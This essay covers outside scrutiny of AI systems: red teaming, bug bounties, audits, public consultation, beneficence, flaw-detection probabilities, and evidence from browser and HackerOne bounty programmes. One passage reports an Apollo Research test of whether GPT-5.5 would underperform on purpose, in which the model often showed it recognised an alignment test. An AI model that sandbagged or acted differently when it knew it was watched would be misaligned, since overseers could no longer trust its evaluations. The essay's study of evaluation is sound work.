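# Public scrutiny and expert review as a means of improving AI system trustworthiness

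## Forms of outside scrutiny and how their effect is measured

Outside scrutiny of artificial intelligence is the examination of an AI system by people who do not work for the organisation that builds or supplies it. The examiners may be specialists or members of the public. Developers, governments and researchers promote the practice because they assume that a system outsiders have tried to break ends up safer than one tested only by its makers, and that people have better reason to rely on it. Testing this assumption requires distinguishing between the discovery of a flaw, its repair and any lasting improvement in the system.

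In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, a nonprofit commissioned a test of seven AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, using common questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or factually wrong, and that 5.9% could lead a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

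Two of the developers responded when NPR covered the test in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test ran through its interface for programmers. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web version. The outside testers had clearly found something, but no one can tell from these statements whether voters got better answers as a result.

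### Four forms of scrutiny

*Red teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its flaws. The practice comes from the military and computer security. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and three public events. It reports that most exercises on generative AI follow four steps. Organisers assemble a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and then analyse the results to reduce that behaviour and test later models. The third step is mostly writing prompts. A developer that runs the exercise also designs it. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) lists the scope, the choice of testers, the model version they see and the format of their reports among the company's decisions. Before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI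 worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages, according to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

A *bug bounty* is a standing or time-limited offer to pay for reports of flaws. Software companies run them for security holes, and Longpre and Appel observed in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that AI developers often limited theirs to security too. Some developers have since widened the scope. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI opened a public bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). People call these wider offers flaw bounties, or bias bounties if they target unfair treatment of particular groups. Bounties pay only for usable reports. Under Anthropic's security bounty, a report too vague for staff to reproduce the problem earns nothing.

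An *audit* is a structured check of a system, or of a developer's practices, against stated criteria, with a reported result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish two activities that an audit may include. Evaluation measures or characterises a property of a system or of the organisation behind it. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. For the most capable systems, they propose audits that include both and have deep access to non-public information. They wrote that no auditing met this standard at the end of 2025, though a few early reviews reached the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

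*Public consultation* means asking people how a system should behave or what rules should bind it, rather than asking them to break it. Singh and colleagues point out that public red-teaming events limit the public to evaluating finished systems, whereas a consultation can in principle reach a developer while the design is still open.

| | Who looks | What access | Who pays | Who may publish | Who must act |
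|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Experts the organiser picks, sometimes the public | Queries, often to unreleased versions | Usually the developer | Usually the developer, or testers with its approval | No one; the developer decides |
| Bug bounty | Anyone, or invited researchers | Usually the product as users see it | The developer, per accepted report | Often the hunter only with permission | No one; the developer decides |
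| Audit | Specialist firms, institutes, academics | Anything from public queries to internal records | The developer, a funder or a government | Depends on the contract or the law | The developer, where a law or contract says so |
| Public consultation | Users, affected people, citizens | Often none; participants see questions or draft rules | The developer or a government | The organiser | No one, unless a law requires a response |

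The voting test doesn't fit neatly into any row, since the nonprofit had no arrangement with the companies. Longpre and Appel call a developer's own staff first parties, its contractors second parties, and only evaluators without a contract third parties. By these definitions, much of what developers call third-party assessment is second-party work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the usual terms. Outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company must review and approve what they publish, checking for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers all of them payment, though some decline, and the payment never depends on the result.

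Arrangements for outside review differ in how freely reviewers can publish their findings. In a survey of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, listed possible terms ranging from free publication once the model is released to publication after the company has reviewed the findings and possibly had material removed. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* bars participants from disclosing flaws without permission, even after the company has resolved them.

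Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes charitable support as too unpredictable to replace company funding. It proposes that developers pay into a common fund, so that no assessor depends financially on the company it is assessing.

### Degrees of access

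*Black-box access* is permission only to send inputs to a system and see its outputs. *White-box access* is permission to inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the intermediate values it computes while handling an input). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds grey-box access for the many arrangements in between, and "outside-the-box" access for surrounding material such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

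Each degree of access makes different tests possible. A black-box tester has to guess which inputs might cause trouble, because there are far too many to try them all. A tester who has the weights can calculate which change to a prompt pushes the model towards a forbidden answer. White-box access also allows fine-tuning, a brief period of further training that can bring out harmful abilities the model does not normally display. It also lets the tester examine the system's components separately. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, a black-box tester cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a separate filter that blocked its answer.

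*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit, works regardless of the system's internal design, and gives results that reflect how the system behaves in practice. This conflicts less than it may seem with the view that black-box access is insufficient, since an audit can need more than the minimum. Black-box access was enough for the voting test because voters see only the system's answers, but it would be a poor way to look for a failure triggered by one rare phrase. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators get the same access as any ordinary user, so most cannot choose a deeper form of access.

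### Trustworthiness and trust

Trustworthiness is how much a system deserves to be relied on, given its actual safety, fairness and reliability. Trust is how much people do rely on it or believe in it. Either can exist without the other, and Brundage and colleagues give an example of each. Investors trusted Enron and Wirecard, whose accounts were audited, until both collapsed in fraud scandals. After China's 2008 contaminated milk scandal, distrust spread from company to company and lasted for years, so even a dairy with clean milk could lose its customers' trust.

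Outside scrutiny can affect an AI system's trustworthiness and people's trust in it separately. If a developer quietly repairs everything its red team found, the system improves but nobody outside trusts it more. If the developer publicizes the red teaming but repairs little, trust may rise with little improvement in the system. Developers tend to state both aims together. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI companies, writes that outside assessments may help to "confirm or build confidence in safety claims". Evidence that an assessment built confidence among its audience is not evidence that it confirmed the claims about the system.

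### From access to outcome

Outside scrutiny improves a system through five steps: access, detection, reporting, repair and measurement of the outcome. It can fail at any step, and an early failure makes the later steps irrelevant. If each of the first four steps succeeded 80% of the time (an invented figure), independently of the others, only about 41 of every 100 flaws would be repaired.

Researchers lack adequate access when terms of service deter them from testing a system. Longpre and Appel mention clauses against "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection", which, read broadly, forbid much ordinary testing. Access is also inadequate, though less visibly, when researchers test a different version from the one people use. This was Anthropic's main point in its reply to the voting test.

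Detection depends on the testers' skill, time and depth of access, but it can also fail because some models recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the evaluation group Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, against none in the comparison condition. A clean result from such a model is still some evidence, but weaker than the same result from a model that did not suspect a test.

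According to Longpre and Appel, many researchers who find a flaw keep it to themselves, or tell only one developer when it affects several, because they lack legal protection and a shared reporting channel. They propose a standard flaw report that gives the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policy it violates and, for bad outputs, how often they appear. Frequency matters more for AI than for ordinary software because a chatbot may give a wrong answer on one attempt and a right one on the next.

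Whether a flaw gets fixed depends mostly on the developer. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, November 2026) reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of security holes in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. Fixes were available for the five flaws the firm had identified publicly, but many of the dozens it had disclosed privately still had none. Publicity may get flaws fixed, but the difference could also arise because security researchers often wait for a fix before they publish.

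A completed repair may change little. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Repairs can also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues describe current assessments as one-off snapshots of products that companies often update without inviting the assessors back.

### What counts as an outcome gain

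An outcome gain is a measured improvement in a system that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without the scrutiny. Establishing such a gain requires three things.

The first is a measurement made in the same way before and after the scrutiny. In the voting case, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September 2026 on a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. That figure can't be compared with October's 13.9% to show improvement, because it includes incomplete answers, while the October figure counts answers that were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. Testing conditions matter as much as definitions, because changing them could alter results enough to obscure any effect of scrutiny. OpenAI's playbook cites a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which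 performance rose by up to 59% when the testers let the model process 100 million tokens (fragments of text) instead of 10 million.

The second is a comparison system that was similar at the start and escaped the scrutiny. AI systems change all the time for reasons unrelated to any outsider, so a fall in errors after an audit proves little alone. The usual calculation subtracts one change from the other:

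gain = (errors before − errors after, scrutinised system) − (errors before − errors after, comparison system)

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot named in an audit goes from 30% wrong answers to 18%, while one that no audit mentioned goes from 30% to 23%. The first improved by 12 percentage points, but it probably would have improved by 7 without the audit, which leaves 5 attributable to the audit.

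Subtracting the comparison system's improvement from the audited system's assumes that both would have improved equally without the audit. This is doubtful for AI because developers can usually choose whether to admit outside auditors, and those who do may be more careful, which would inflate the audit's apparent effect. The audit may also improve the comparison system, since similar systems often share flaws and a rival developer may read the published audit and fix its own product. The calculation would then underestimate the audit's effect.

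The third requirement is a test the developer could not prepare for. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Even an outsider's test loses value once its questions circulate, because they may end up in the next model's training data. OpenAI turns red-team findings into automated tests for later models. This is a sensible way to stop old faults from returning, but a good score shows only that the developer has dealt with problems it already knew about.

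Evaluators can use private or freshly written questions to make a test harder to train for. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started a programme of independent evaluations on blind data. But secrecy also makes a test harder for others to check. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on a Canadian government site, asks evaluators to disclose enough for others to judge a test and, where feasible, replicate it. One compromise is to publish the method and a retired set of questions while keeping the live set private.

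### What each kind of evidence can carry

Evidence that falls short of these three requirements can still tell us about part of the chain. In an experiment, for example, researchers might plant a fault in a model, give several teams different degrees of access, and see which teams find it. Because the researchers control how much access each team gets, they can tell whether access affected the result. But these experiments usually measure only detection, and a planted fault may be easier or harder to spot than one that arose by accident.

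Before-and-after studies track real products through to repair, so they come closest to answering the question people care about, whether scrutiny improves AI systems. They need a good comparison group to support a claim that scrutiny caused a change; otherwise, they show only that the system changed afterward.

A case report describes a single episode. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, cite testing by British and American government institutes that identified safety problems, which developers then addressed before release. Such a report shows that outside testing can lead to fixes, but not how often it does, because readers seldom learn how many other tests found nothing or led to no changes, and developers often have a say in which episodes become public. It also doesn't show whether the company's own staff would have found the same problem soon afterward.

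Surveys measure what people think, so they are well suited to studying trust and can also record whether practitioners believe that scrutiny changed their work. They cannot measure trustworthiness, because users who feel safer after hearing that an auditor has examined a chatbot may feel just as safe when the audit was poor.

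## Beneficence and the reasons to expect scrutiny to help or fail

The ethical case for outside scrutiny rests on beneficence, the principle of doing good for others, which includes preventing harm and weighing benefits against harms. The principle came to AI from medical research, where it has been linked to expert review since the 1970s.

### From medical research to AI

From 1932 the US Public Health Service followed 399 poor Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them, to record the natural course of the disease. By 1945 doctors knew that penicillin worked, but the Service considered the data too important to give up. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* (White, 2020) recounts that the Service reached similar decisions in later reviews, the last in 1969. The study ended in 1972, after the journalist Jean Heller exposed it in a newspaper.

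In 1974 Congress set up a commission to identify the principles that should govern research on people. Its Belmont Report, which appeared in April 1979, sets out three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The US health department (HHS) reproduces the text in *Read the Belmont Report*.

The commission defined "beneficence" as an obligation, a stronger sense than the common one of kindness beyond the call of duty. It gave two rules: do not harm, and maximise possible benefits while minimising possible harms. The rules can conflict, because researchers may have to expose someone to risk to learn what is harmful. The commission therefore asked for a systematic comparison of risks and benefits. It also wanted someone to check whether an investigator's own estimates were reasonable given known facts and other studies. Under US rules, a review board must approve a study before researchers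 may enrol anyone.

It is hard to establish whether all this made research safer. White treats the scarcity of recent abuses as a sign that the rules protect subjects. They may well do so, but medicine changed in many other ways over the same decades. The effect of the principles is even harder to isolate, because the health department had issued its protective rules in May 1974, almost five years before the Belmont Report appeared. *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles* describes opinion as still divided over how the report affected policy.

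Two American bioethicists, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, gave beneficence its standard form in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which also came out in 1979. *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* summarizes their principle in three parts: one ought to prevent and remove harm, do and promote good, and weigh an action's possible goods against its possible harms. They treated the duty not to inflict harm, or nonmaleficence, as a separate principle, whereas the commission had included it in beneficence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, Beauchamp explains that people owe it to everyone not to harm them, and that the law can reasonably punish those who do. Duties to help usually ask more of a person and may favour some people over others, and failing to fulfil them seldom justifies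 punishment.

Computing research needed broader protections than the old rules, which covered "human subjects", roughly the people an investigator deals with directly or holds private information about. A security researcher who runs live malicious software may never deal with anyone and still accidentally infect strangers' computers. In *The Menlo Report* (2012), written with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues asked researchers to consider whether their work could harm anyone, including people who weren't its subjects. They also asked researchers to list everyone with a stake in the research, including criminals who might read the results. They added a fourth principle to the three Belmont principles, respect for law and the public interest, which covers openness about methods and results.

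They wrote that researchers must bring plausible risks to light themselves rather than leave that to a review board. They cautioned that boards often had too little computing expertise to recognise risky data and might wrongly exempt a dangerous study from full review.

By 2019 the same vocabulary had spread through AI ethics. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) compared six prominent sets of AI principles, 47 principles in total. They found that these fitted the four principles of bioethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) plus a fifth, explicability, which means that people can understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it. They argued that AI cannot be beneficent unless we can understand the good or harm it is actually doing. This comes close to an argument for scrutiny, because someone has to investigate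 those effects before we can understand them.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 84 sets of guidelines. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, non-maleficence in 60 and beneficence in 41. The documents that mentioned doing good rarely defined it. Companies tended to speak of benefits to customers, while many other issuers spoke of "everyone" or "humanity". Data protection offices and nonprofits were the main advocates of audits as a way to achieve transparency, while companies, which would have to undergo the audits, mostly proposed technical solutions.

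### The argument and its empirical premise

The argument from beneficence to outside scrutiny has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers should do good and prevent harm.
2. They cannot see all the harms their systems may cause.
3. Outsiders can reveal some of the harms that developers miss.
4. Therefore, developers should invite outsiders to examine their systems.

The first premise is open to dispute. The economist Milton Friedman held that a company's only legitimate purpose is to make profits for its shareholders. The philosopher Bernard Gert denied that people have a general duty to help others, outside special roles such as that of a doctor. But Gert accepted duties not to cause harm, and those are enough to cover most AI flaws. For example, a developer whose chatbot gives voters the wrong deadline helps cause any harm that results.

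The second premise has good support. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) points out that large, multidisciplinary teams often build AI systems, and that no single person may fully understand the result. The people who design and train an AI system may also never learn how their choices affected anyone, whereas a doctor often sees how a patient responds to treatment.

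The third premise doesn't follow from the second, because outsiders know less about the system and may find a flaw that staff overlook just as hard to see. The case for the third premise is that outsiders know things staff don't. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI's real-world effects, says that red teaming needs people of diverse backgrounds and expertise to cover the range of possible harms. A nurse may notice a dangerous dosage that a software engineer would miss.

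Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not yet follow, because the duty is to prevent harm and revealing a harm is different from preventing it. Beauchamp describes an influential account of when one person owes help to another. The other person must be at risk of significant loss or damage to a basic interest. The helper's action must be necessary, alone or together with others, to prevent the loss, and likely to prevent it. It must also carry no significant risk or burden for the helper, and its benefits must outweigh any remaining burden.

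Each of these conditions raises a factual question about scrutiny. An outside test is unnecessary if the developer's staff would have caught the same flaw a week later. It is unlikely to prevent harm if nobody reads the report. And it may be burdensome, since testing takes staff time, can delay a useful product and may leak secrets. A developer could accept every moral claim in the argument and still decline to invite outsiders, on the grounds that they would find little and that the money would prevent more harm if spent on more internal testing. Settling that disagreement requires knowing how often scrutiny improves outcomes, which ethics can't establish.

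*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) takes the view that organisations need not address every risk their red teamers find, but benefit greatly from knowing how a system may fail before they release it. That seems right, since a developer who can't fix a fault can still warn users, restrict a feature or postpone the launch. But this knowledge prevents harm only if it changes a decision.

Another reply appeals to the other Belmont principles rather than to outcomes. Respect for persons might entitle people to a say over systems that make decisions about them, and justice might require developers to hear from those who bear the risks. On this view, a developer could owe the public a consultation even if it changes nothing in the product. I think this would be a good reason to hold one, but it doesn't support the claim that consultation makes AI systems better.

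### Weak principles, costs to testers and published flaws

Mittelstadt's main objection is that a principle does little by itself. Medicine could make its principles work, he argues, because it had four things that AI development lacks:

- a shared aim, the patient's health, backed by a duty to put the patient's interests first
- a long professional history with settled norms
- proven methods for turning principles into practice
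- legal and professional sanctions, such as the loss of a licence

AI companies owe their main duty to shareholders, and signing an ethics code costs them nothing while improving their reputation. In one study, the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis also found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

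Developers could ignore the argument from beneficence even if it is sound. Mittelstadt still recommends independent ethical auditing, licences for developers of high-risk AI and more outside access to commercial development. He objects to principles without enforcement, and that objection applies equally to an audit whose findings nobody has to act on. Most outside testers of AI have no power to stop a release, unlike a medical review board, which can stop a study before it starts.

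Scrutiny can also harm the people who do it. *Reality Check* notes that red teaming may expose testers to toxic and violent content. The Belmont commission counted psychological harm among the risks of research, alongside physical, legal, social and economic harm, and its rules extend naturally to testers. It asked researchers to limit risks to those necessary for the purpose, and to consider whether they needed human subjects at all. A developer could likewise use software to generate and screen routine attacks, and reserve human testers for cases that need judgement. The commission also warned against repeatedly recruiting the same disadvantaged groups because they are easy to reach. That warning matters when a developer wants testers from communities its product may harm, since those people would face the risks of both the testing and the product.

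The risk from publishing a flaw falls on other people. Dittrich and colleagues describe the balance of benefit and harm as a function of time, because attackers may exploit a published weakness faster than anyone can repair it. Suppose attackers need three days to exploit a flaw and the developer needs 30 days to fix it. Immediate publication then gives attackers 27 days to use the flaw before it is fixed. If the tester reports the flaw privately and waits 30 days before publishing, attackers lose those 27 days unless they discover the flaw themselves.

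The weakness of private reporting is that it removes the pressure of publicity. A developer who faces no deadline may take 200 days to fix a flaw, leaving users exposed throughout. Security researchers often compromise by reporting privately and setting a date for publication. This works less well for models whose weights anyone can download, because repairs don't reach the copies people already have. These problems don't make secrecy safe, and Dittrich and colleagues also warn that trying to avert all risk can deter beneficial research.

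### The chance of finding and repairing a flaw

According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), AI red teaming lacks a coherent theoretical foundation, but practitioners mostly aim for coverage, a complete view of the ways a system can cause harm. Elementary probability gives some idea of how much coverage a group of testers can achieve.

Take a single flaw, and suppose that each tester has the same chance *p* of finding it. One tester misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* testers work independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore:

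chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Number of testers | Each has a 5% chance | Each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 64% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

Twenty testers who would each probably miss a flaw can still be more likely than not to find it between them, which is the best argument for inviting many people. But if each tester has only a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw, a hundred testers have less than a one-in-ten chance of finding it, and it takes 693 to reach even odds. Raising each tester's chance can do more than adding testers. If deeper access or greater skill raised that chance to 1%, the same hundred testers would find the flaw 63% of the time. Nobody knows this chance for most flaws, though public red-teaming contests offer some clues.

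The formula also holds only if the testers are independent. If all 20 try the same prompts, they succeed or fail together, and their joint chance of finding a fault stays at 5%. If they fall into four groups of five like-minded people, it rises only to about 19%. If a fault appears only in a language that none of them speaks, *p* is zero, and adding more testers of the same kind doesn't help. Diversity among testers therefore has practical value, apart from any question of fairness.

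Test results are easy to misread because some of a system's many flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose each tester has a 5% chance of finding each of 50 flaws and a 0.1% chance of finding each of 50 others. A fresh group of 20 testers examines the system in each round, and the developer repairs everything they find. On average, the first group finds 33 flaws, the second 12 and the third 5. About 49 flaws then remain, 47 of them the hard ones, although the falling counts make the system look nearly clean.

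Detection is also only the start. Suppose the 20 testers have a 64% chance of finding a flaw, a flaw that someone finds has a 50% chance of reaching the developer in a usable report, and the developer repairs 80% of what it hears about. With these invented figures, the chance that the flaw gets repaired is:

64% × 50% × 80% ≈ 26%

Doubling the number of testers from 20 to 40 would raise the result from 26% to 35%. Keeping 20 testers but raising the chance of a report from 50% to 90% would bring it to 46%. An organiser with a fixed budget might therefore do better to spend it on a reporting channel than on more testers. These figures assume that a single obstacle to reporting, such as a missing channel, affects all the finders together. If each finder decides separately whether to report, the 26% becomes 32%, because when one person stays silent, someone else who found the same flaw may still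 report it.

Even then, a repair improves outcomes only if the developer's own staff would not have found and fixed the flaw just as soon. If they would have done so for half of those flaws, the 26% falls to 13%.

### What developers and auditors stand to gain

How likely people are to report and fix flaws in AI systems depends on what they have to gain or lose. Adam Smith thought customers could not rely on the benevolence of butchers, brewers and bakers, who serve them out of self-interest. If AI developers are similar, scrutiny has to work by making it in their interest to build safe systems.

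Scrutiny most obviously improves AI systems by putting developers' reputations at risk. A developer that cares only about money will repair a flaw if the repair costs less than the expected loss from leaving it, which is the chance of exposure multiplied by the damage exposure would do. If a repair costs $200,000, a scandal would cost $1 million, and the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected loss is $100,000 and the developer leaves the flaw in place. If outside testers raise the chance to 40%, the expected loss is $400,000 and the repair becomes worthwhile. The developer may make the repair before the testers arrive, in which case scrutiny improves the system even though the testers find nothing, and a count of their findings would not include this benefit.

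This pressure fades because, as Mittelstadt observes, reputational risks matter only while the public keeps them in mind. It also disappears if the developer can keep the findings private. Concern for reputation also gives developers a reason to refuse scrutiny, since inviting testers who may publish raises the chance of exposure. That reason is strongest for the developers with the most to hide, so voluntary scrutiny may tend to miss the systems that need it most.

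When a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor may lose the next contract to a more lenient rival if its report is harsh. The auditor's concern for its reputation discourages leniency only if outsiders can eventually tell a bad audit from a good one, which is difficult when serious failures are rare or take years to appear.

A developer can shop around for a favourable report even when every auditor is honest. Suppose a system should fail, but each of three independent auditors has a 20% chance of mistakenly passing it. If the developer can consult all three in private and publish only a favourable report, its chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. This is the detection formula applied to mistaken passes.

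Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms of engagement make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and that staff wait a set period before moving between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, and they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Researchers can test such changes, as economists did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

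An independent auditor may still measure the wrong thing. Mittelstadt reports that professionals often treat ethics codes as checklists, following the letter rather than the spirit, and developers can treat audit criteria the same way. Suppose a team has time to fix 20 faults before a release. Without an audit, it would fix the 20 most harmful. If it knows that an audit will check for 20 minor faults, it may fix those instead. The system then gets a perfect audit score but is more dangerous than it would have been without the audit. This is another reason to use tests that developers cannot prepare for.

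A favourable result can also mislead the people who rely on it. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a system contains a particular flaw, and then hears that outside testers did not find it. If 20 testers each had a 5% chance of finding it, the user should lower that estimate to about 26%. If 100 testers each had a 0.1% chance, the estimate should fall only to 47.5%. Few users know which situation they are in, and "100 experts found no problem" sounds more reassuring than "20 experts" did. Results also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

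Scrutiny that reassures people can weaken later scrutiny. Jobin and colleagues found that many guidelines, especially those from companies, called for building public trust in AI, while fewer warned that trust may reduce scrutiny and weaken some obligations of AI producers. Reassurance can also change how much people use a system. If an audit leads to repairs that cut harmful failures from 10 to 8 per thousand uses, but the reassurance increases use by 30%, total failures rise by 4%. The extra use may bring benefits that outweigh those failures, and beneficence requires counting both.

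## Evidence from software security, pollution audits and peer review

Software vendors, factories and scientific journals opened themselves to outside scrutiny long before AI developers did. Researchers have studied how many flaws outsiders find in these fields, whether anyone repairs them and whether paid auditors tell the truth.

### Disclosure and the speed of repair

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested whether publishing a flaw makes the vendor fix it sooner. It used records from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, and from the security website SecurityFocus. It estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing the patch on any given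 day, disclosure would raise that to nearly 2.5% and cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones.

The data come from ordinary events rather than an experiment. If researchers tend to publish when they know a patch is nearly ready, publication will seem to speed up patches that were about to appear anyway. The study also does not measure how many users installed the patch after its release or whether attackers broke in first. But the estimated effect is large, and it supports the worry that private reporting without a deadline lets a developer delay a patch.

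### What browser bounties cost and found

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examines about three years of bounties for Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox web browsers.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average cost per bounty | about $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws in security advisories that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |

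SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* gives the figures behind the conclusion that the Chrome and Firefox bounty programmes compared well with hiring full-time security researchers. Since they began, the Chrome programme had cost an average of $485 a day and the Firefox programme $658 a day, while a single developer on a browser security team cost about $500 a day. Google had paid 371 bounties for flaws in stable releases of Chrome, while its most prolific internal researcher had found 263 flaws.

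Bounties are cheap partly because the hunters bear much of the cost. Most people who received a reward from either programme received only one, and the work typically paid less than a full-time job. Those who found nothing were unpaid. The totals also exclude the time staff spent checking reports, including the worthless ones.

Without the bounties, fewer than a quarter of the patched flaws might have stayed open, because staff might have found some of them soon afterwards. A report prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw before the vendor fixed it. Mozilla now addresses part of this problem by steering rewards towards novel research and away from reports that repeat what open-source tools or its internal processes already catch (*Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026*, 2026).

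Bounties have also risen. Mozilla used to pay a fixed $3,000 for Firefox flaws, and its *Client Bug Bounty Program* now offers up to $20,000 for a serious one. The increase might mean that serious flaws have become harder to find, but vendors also compete with criminal buyers, who according to Finifter et al. were already paying far more than vendors.

A bug bounty's record is a poor guide to how safe the product is. Firefox had far more critical flaws than Chrome although their bounty programmes cost about the same, and Finifter and colleagues attributed this to the browsers' different architectures. Running a browser's riskier parts in separate processes with few privileges limits what an attacker can do with any one flaw, and outside scrutiny can't easily make up for a weaker design.

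The two browsers were also unusually attractive targets. Finifter and his co-authors expected bounties to work better for higher-profile projects and to be worth less to vendors that lose little from a security incident. On that reasoning, a famous chatbot would attract many more bounty hunters than an obscure program that screens job applicants, even if the screening program's errors did more harm to the people it screened.

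### Whether more searchers keep finding more

The programmer Eric Raymond put the case for inviting many testers in a slogan, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, tested it on 35 public bounty programmes that companies ran through the platform HackerOne. Across programmes, the number of rewarded bugs grew slightly faster than the number of researchers taking part:

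bugs found ∝ (number of researchers)^1.10

With this exponent, a programme with twice as many researchers finds about 2.14 times as many bugs, and one with ten times as many researchers finds about 12.6 times as many.

This looks better than the detection formula in the previous section, where each extra tester adds less than the one before. But that formula covers a single flaw, which people can discover only once, while a large program has many flaws and new code keeps adding more. The comparison is also between different companies, and popular products may attract more researchers and contain more bugs for other reasons. If so, doubling the number of researchers at one company would achieve less than the exponent implies.

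For an individual researcher, returns fall quickly. Within one programme, the frequency of finds drops steeply with their rank (first, second, third and so on), roughly as the rank raised to the power −1.85. The researcher's total reward grows as the rank to the power 1.40. Multiplying the two gives the expected payoff:

expected payoff ∝ rank^(−1.85 + 1.40) = rank^(−0.45)

At the tenth bug a researcher finds in one programme, the expected payoff is about 35% of its value at the first. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff rises slowly with each further find, so researchers have reason to move between programmes. Maillart and colleagues explain this by each person's skills and habits of mind. Someone who has found the bugs that their own approach reveals will find few others in the same software, but a newcomer may see them at once. The effort of searching could also explain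 some of the pattern, but the data didn't show how long anyone spent on it.

Discovery also tends to slow as a programme ages. Most programmes had a burst of discoveries within weeks of launch, after which the rate fell roughly as time to the power −0.4, or by about 60% for each tenfold increase in age. Twitter was among the exceptions, with an almost constant rate. Rival launches drew researchers away too. In the simplest statistical model, each new programme was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month.

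Maillart and colleagues recommend that companies recruit newcomers rather than try harder to keep researchers who have already done well, and that they direct attention to major code changes. Both suggestions make sense for AI. A developer that invites the same red team to every release probably learns less each time, at least about the kinds of fault those testers are good at finding. A falling number of reports could mean that the system has improved, or that the testers have run out of ideas or gone elsewhere.

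### Patching software and changing a model

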